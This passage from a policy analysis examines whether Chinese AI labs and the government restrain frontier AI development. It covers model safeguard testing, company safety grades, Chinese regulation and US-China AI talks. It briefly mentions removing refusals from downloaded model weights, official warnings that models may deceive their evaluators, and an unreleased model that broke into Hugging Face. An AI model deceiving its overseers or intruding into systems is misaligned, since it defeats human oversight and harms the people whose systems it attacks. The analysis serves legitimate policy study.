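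The comparison with US models is somewhat unequal. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the US models' safeguards with all the filters their makers apply for the public. Zhipu's online service may block requests that the bare model answers. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. However, anyone with enough hardware can run the bare model as CAISI did, and can even modify it to stop refusing requests. CAISI therefore treats its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model.

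OpenAI's clause on rivals would apply here if GLM-5.2 were a High system, but CAISI did not use OpenAI's thresholds, so its report does not establish whether it was. If an open-weight model ever reaches that level, its developer will struggle to claim safeguards comparable to those of a company that keeps its weights private.

### Grades for companies on both sides

The Future of Life Institute's index compares the companies themselves. Its staff collected public evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their scores. One of the experts, Zeng Yi, is also a leader of CnAISDA; the other six work in North America or Britain. The table leaves out the governance and information sharing areas.

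| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
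| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five US companies average 1.78. This gap is clear, but the one between Anthropic and xAI, both US companies, is about twice as large. The United States therefore also has a careless competitor that could set the pace.

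All three Chinese companies fail in both risk assessment and existential safety. They trail the US leaders by more on risk assessment, because no company does well on existential safety. Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, which the December pledge left vague. The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and it describes leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". The source of the restraint matters less for the race premise than for a grade, because a company that is careful only because of the law is still careful about what the law covers.

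The grades depend partly on how much each company disclosed. Zhipu answered the questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the experts could judge those two only on public information. DeepSeek's fall from a D to an F since the previous edition might therefore reflect its lack of response as well as its conduct.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as a red line approached, in some cases citing competitors. The leading US companies still test and disclose much more than the Chinese ones, but their lead in willingness to stop alone, the subject of Thompson's third line, has narrowed because they have backed away from their own promises.

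### What Chinese researchers are working on

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports, which began in 2023, count technical papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese research groups. The count was about 15 a month in spring 2024. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

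The monthly count rose by nearly 60% in the ten months between the last two figures. The rise since 2024 looks close to fourfold, but that ratio may be unreliable. The first figure is a monthly rate, while the others are for single months, which a conference deadline can greatly affect. Concordia also may not have defined "frontier safety" the same way each time. AI research as a whole has grown too, so more safety papers do not necessarily mean that safety makes up a larger share of the work.

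According to EconoTimes, the research groups are mostly at universities. Their papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists take these risks seriously and that companies could hire people who know how to test for them, but they provide little evidence about what companies do in the week before a release.

Concordia also tests models itself, through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so a change of method may explain some of that rise. The first-quarter result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that companies will restrain themselves,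 because the argument about slowing down starts from the danger of losing control.

Concordia co-wrote the Shanghai framework and runs safety forums at WAIC, so it has a stake in Chinese AI safety succeeding. Its unflattering findings, such as the generic disclosures and the stagnation, are therefore more credible than its encouraging ones.

### Measures that may have cost something

Three company decisions from the autumn of 2026 come closer to the sacrifices that would persuade a sceptic. In September, Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In October, it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. The value of these decisions as evidence depends on how much the companies gave up, which has not been established.

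Zhipu's staged release, which gave some users a model before others, is potentially the strongest evidence of the three. If Zhipu withheld the weights while it looked for dangers, it gave rivals time to publish first and risked losing developers who build on whichever open model is currently best. It also kept the option of changing its mind, which it would have lost by publishing the weights. If it only opened its own online service in phases, it gave up much less. Chinese companies are also short of computing power, and a company without enough chips to serve everyone has a non-safety reason to admit users gradually. Until Zhipu's reasons are known, the delay is only modest evidence of sincerity.

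Moonshot had not signed the December pledge, yet its curbs were a specific step against a severe risk. The pledge did not require signatories such as DeepSeek to take any such step. Turning away attackers loses a company few honest customers, although strict filters also annoy security professionals. The curbs can work on Moonshot's own service, but a determined user can remove them from a downloaded copy of the model.

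ByteDance's department requires salaries and some management attention. Having such a department is roughly what every signatory agrees to under commitment I, and a ByteDance subsidiary had signed in December 2024. The department would be much better evidence if it ever delayed or blocked a model.

Regulatory pressure is enough to explain some other measures. In July 2026 China's internet regulator praised several companies in a notice that the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree included in a digest. MiniMax was detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, DeepSeek had added checks for anomalies in its training data, Alibaba had improved its keyword filters, and Zhipu had built a model to moderate content in several media. The notice reported progress in a campaign in which officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products. The campaign gave companies a reason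 to tighten their filters whether or not they were sincere about safety. Only MiniMax's measure addressed a danger that the Seoul signatories would recognise as severe.

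## What the Chinese government has required and negotiated

Chinese law applies to every company, not only those that signed the pledges. Its main rule on chatbots, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must assess the chatbot's *anquan* and register it with the internet regulator if it could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means any general-purpose chatbot. Provincial officials check the application and can test the model with their own questions.

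TC260 sets the pass marks. Its basic requirements for generative AI, which became a national standard in 2025, include three tests of a model's answers:

| Questions put to the model | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering the 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

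The third test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every question about politics or history. Developers must also sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. An early assessment, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, found that censorship had narrowed what the models would say without ruining their ability to answer open-ended questions. The rules take up staff time and can delay a launch, but they don't limit how capable a model may become.

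### What triggers the rules

These duties all depend on who will use a model, not on its capability or the computing power used to train it. By contrast, California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. China's Interim Measures exempt developers that do not serve the Chinese public, so a lab that builds a powerful model and uses it only in-house has nothing to register. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a Chinese equivalent would have been outside these rules at the time.

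Even so, Cognitive Revolution described China's pre-release testing as stronger than any US requirement and roughly equal to what leading US companies did anyway. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos model has raised fears of AI-driven cyberattacks, and the White House has responded with something close to compulsory approval for frontier models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year, so Beijing may soon have to decide whether to require capability-based approval too.

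Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators might restrict overseas access to the country's best models. By late October, the government had introduced new export controls on AI, though AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, judged that these would not end open-weight releases. Export controls are ambiguous evidence of restraint, because a government would want them whether it was worried about misuse or trying to keep its best technology from rivals.

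### Warnings without legal force

Official guidance covers severe risks more fully than the binding rules do. TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington. The framework warns that models may deceive the people evaluating them, but it puts innovation and development first. It has no legal force of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that version 2.0 also had no legal force but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The internet regulator, which had the power to make the warnings binding, guided the work on version 2.0.

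So far it has done little of that. TC260's emergency response guidelines, issued in September 2025, set out how organisations should classify and handle AI incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks. According to AI Safety in China, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that autumn mentioned AI but created no new binding duties for developers, and was part of a broader strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws.

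The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. Legal experts were still circulating their own drafts in October 2026. Shelving the law removed the obvious place for a rule that a developer must stop at a given threshold, but it does not prove that Beijing rejected such a rule, since the law would have covered much else.

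One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that AI safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. This is consistent with the government's pattern of repeatedly publishing warnings while putting off a decision on how to act on them.

### Whether the scientists speak for the state

SemiAnalysis reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials and found that 86% of those by technical scientists discussed frontier risks or loss of control, compared with 23% of those by officials. Of 42 technical texts, 22 made further development conditional on safety, while none of the officials' texts did.

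A share of 23% is possible only if the review included at least 13 official texts. If officials wrote as the scientists do, each text would have about a 48% chance of leaving the condition out, and the chance that all 13 did so would be below one in 10,000. This calculation wrongly treats the texts as independent random draws. Scientists who worry about AI write more about it, and officials have reason to avoid wording that could bind the government. But that caution is informative, because a state that had decided to make development conditional on safety would have less reason to avoid writing it down.

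The IDAIS statements are poor evidence of state policy, even though senior officials heard them. The scientists do have access. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) account of CnAISDA says the new network raised the standing of Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and State Council adviser Xue Lan. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* argues that China has no coherent state-led line on transformative AI, which leaves room for ideas from outside government. The scientists at IDAIS-Beijing drew a red line against systems that mislead their regulators, and two and a half years later TC260 warned about systems deceiving evaluators, though it may have got the idea elsewhere. Official documents now include the warning but not the scientists' demand to stop.

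A likely reason is that the danger seems distant. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. An official who thinks this way could change course quickly after a serious incident.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

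The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. US officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about US technology restrictions. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) links the stalemate to the make-up of the delegations and recommends that future teams pair senior officials with technical experts. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited one use of AI but not how fast either country could develop the technology. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

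Meanwhile, China promoted its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The proposal was mainly about access to AI and a larger Chinese role in governing it. Such a body could one day host shared testing, but proposing it did not require any Chinese lab to give anything up.

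Talks with Washington resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to open an AI dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

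In July Xi attended WAIC for the first time. He backed AI safety in his speech there, which matters because Chinese officials follow the top leader's priorities. But he repeatedly says that AI must stay under human control, and that is compatible with building it as fast as possible.

A clearer test came in September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for frontier development to slow down. China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". That response is the best direct evidence for Thompson's third line, that China will not slow. But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, so the ministry had reasons to attack his proposal whatever it thought of the risks. Trump rejected a slowdown too, so if such a refusal shows that a government will not restrain itself, that conclusion also applies to the US government.

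The two governments nevertheless held their first AI dialogue that month, as part of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, so the same officials were negotiating AI safety and tariffs. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

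During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). A channel could help if, for example, a runaway AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other and the victim suspected its rival's army. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

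It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that a dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control but not the military agreement. Neither account mentions a separate round of the dialogue. Trump opposed global AI regulation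 on the same trip.

### Three readings of Beijing's intentions

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that any of this will lead to restraint. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue backed by maximum pressure through export controls, in the hope of changing Beijing's calculation. He thinks the two countries will need to cooperate in the long run, because a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both. But he rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments as low, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

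The two-year gap after Geneva and the vagueness of the Chinese announcements fit McGuire's view. His remedy, pressure through chips, is more doubtful because it is weaker if Beijing has already decided to do without American chips. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, as Chinese firms try to build their own, although he thinks the Chinese are many years behind. China also hasn't broken any robust AI commitments, because nobody has offered it any.

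Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued around the time of the Beijing summit that limited technical talks can work (Singer 2026), and MacCarthy and Schonander developed a similar argument in July. They want the two countries to exchange best practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems without negotiating a treaty. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to US models. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has made a similar proposal, which includes technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. She calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic".

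Such talks require little trust, since each side can share a testing method without revealing its best model. For the same reason, each side would learn little about whether the other was holding back. The talks could help a Chinese lab recognise a dangerous model, which matters if the lab would otherwise not know the danger, but they would not oblige it to withhold the model. Holding the first session as part of a trade negotiation made it harder to keep chips and market access out of the discussion.

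The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, that Beijing would accept a deal only if it did not lock China into second place. An equal slowdown might do that. If the United States were six months ahead and both countries halved their speed, China would need 12 months to reach the level the United States had already attained. If only the United States halved its speed, China would catch up in a year, assuming its progress did not depend on copying US work. The Chinese government could therefore fear losing control of AI and still refuse an equal slowdown.

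Cai Cuihong of Fudan University stated a similar condition in May. She wanted both sides to share incident reports and evaluation methods, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Her views are not official policy, but they suggest the objection about second place has support in China.

On Salib's reading, Beijing might accept some terms, but Washington is unlikely to offer them while Trump opposes global rules on AI and Bessent wants US labs to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government determined to win would also complain about being locked into second place, because the complaint might give it time to catch up. An offer of equal inspections, on terms that did not freeze the US lead, could help show which reading is right. Beijing would refuse or cheat if McGuire is right, but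 might accept if Salib is.
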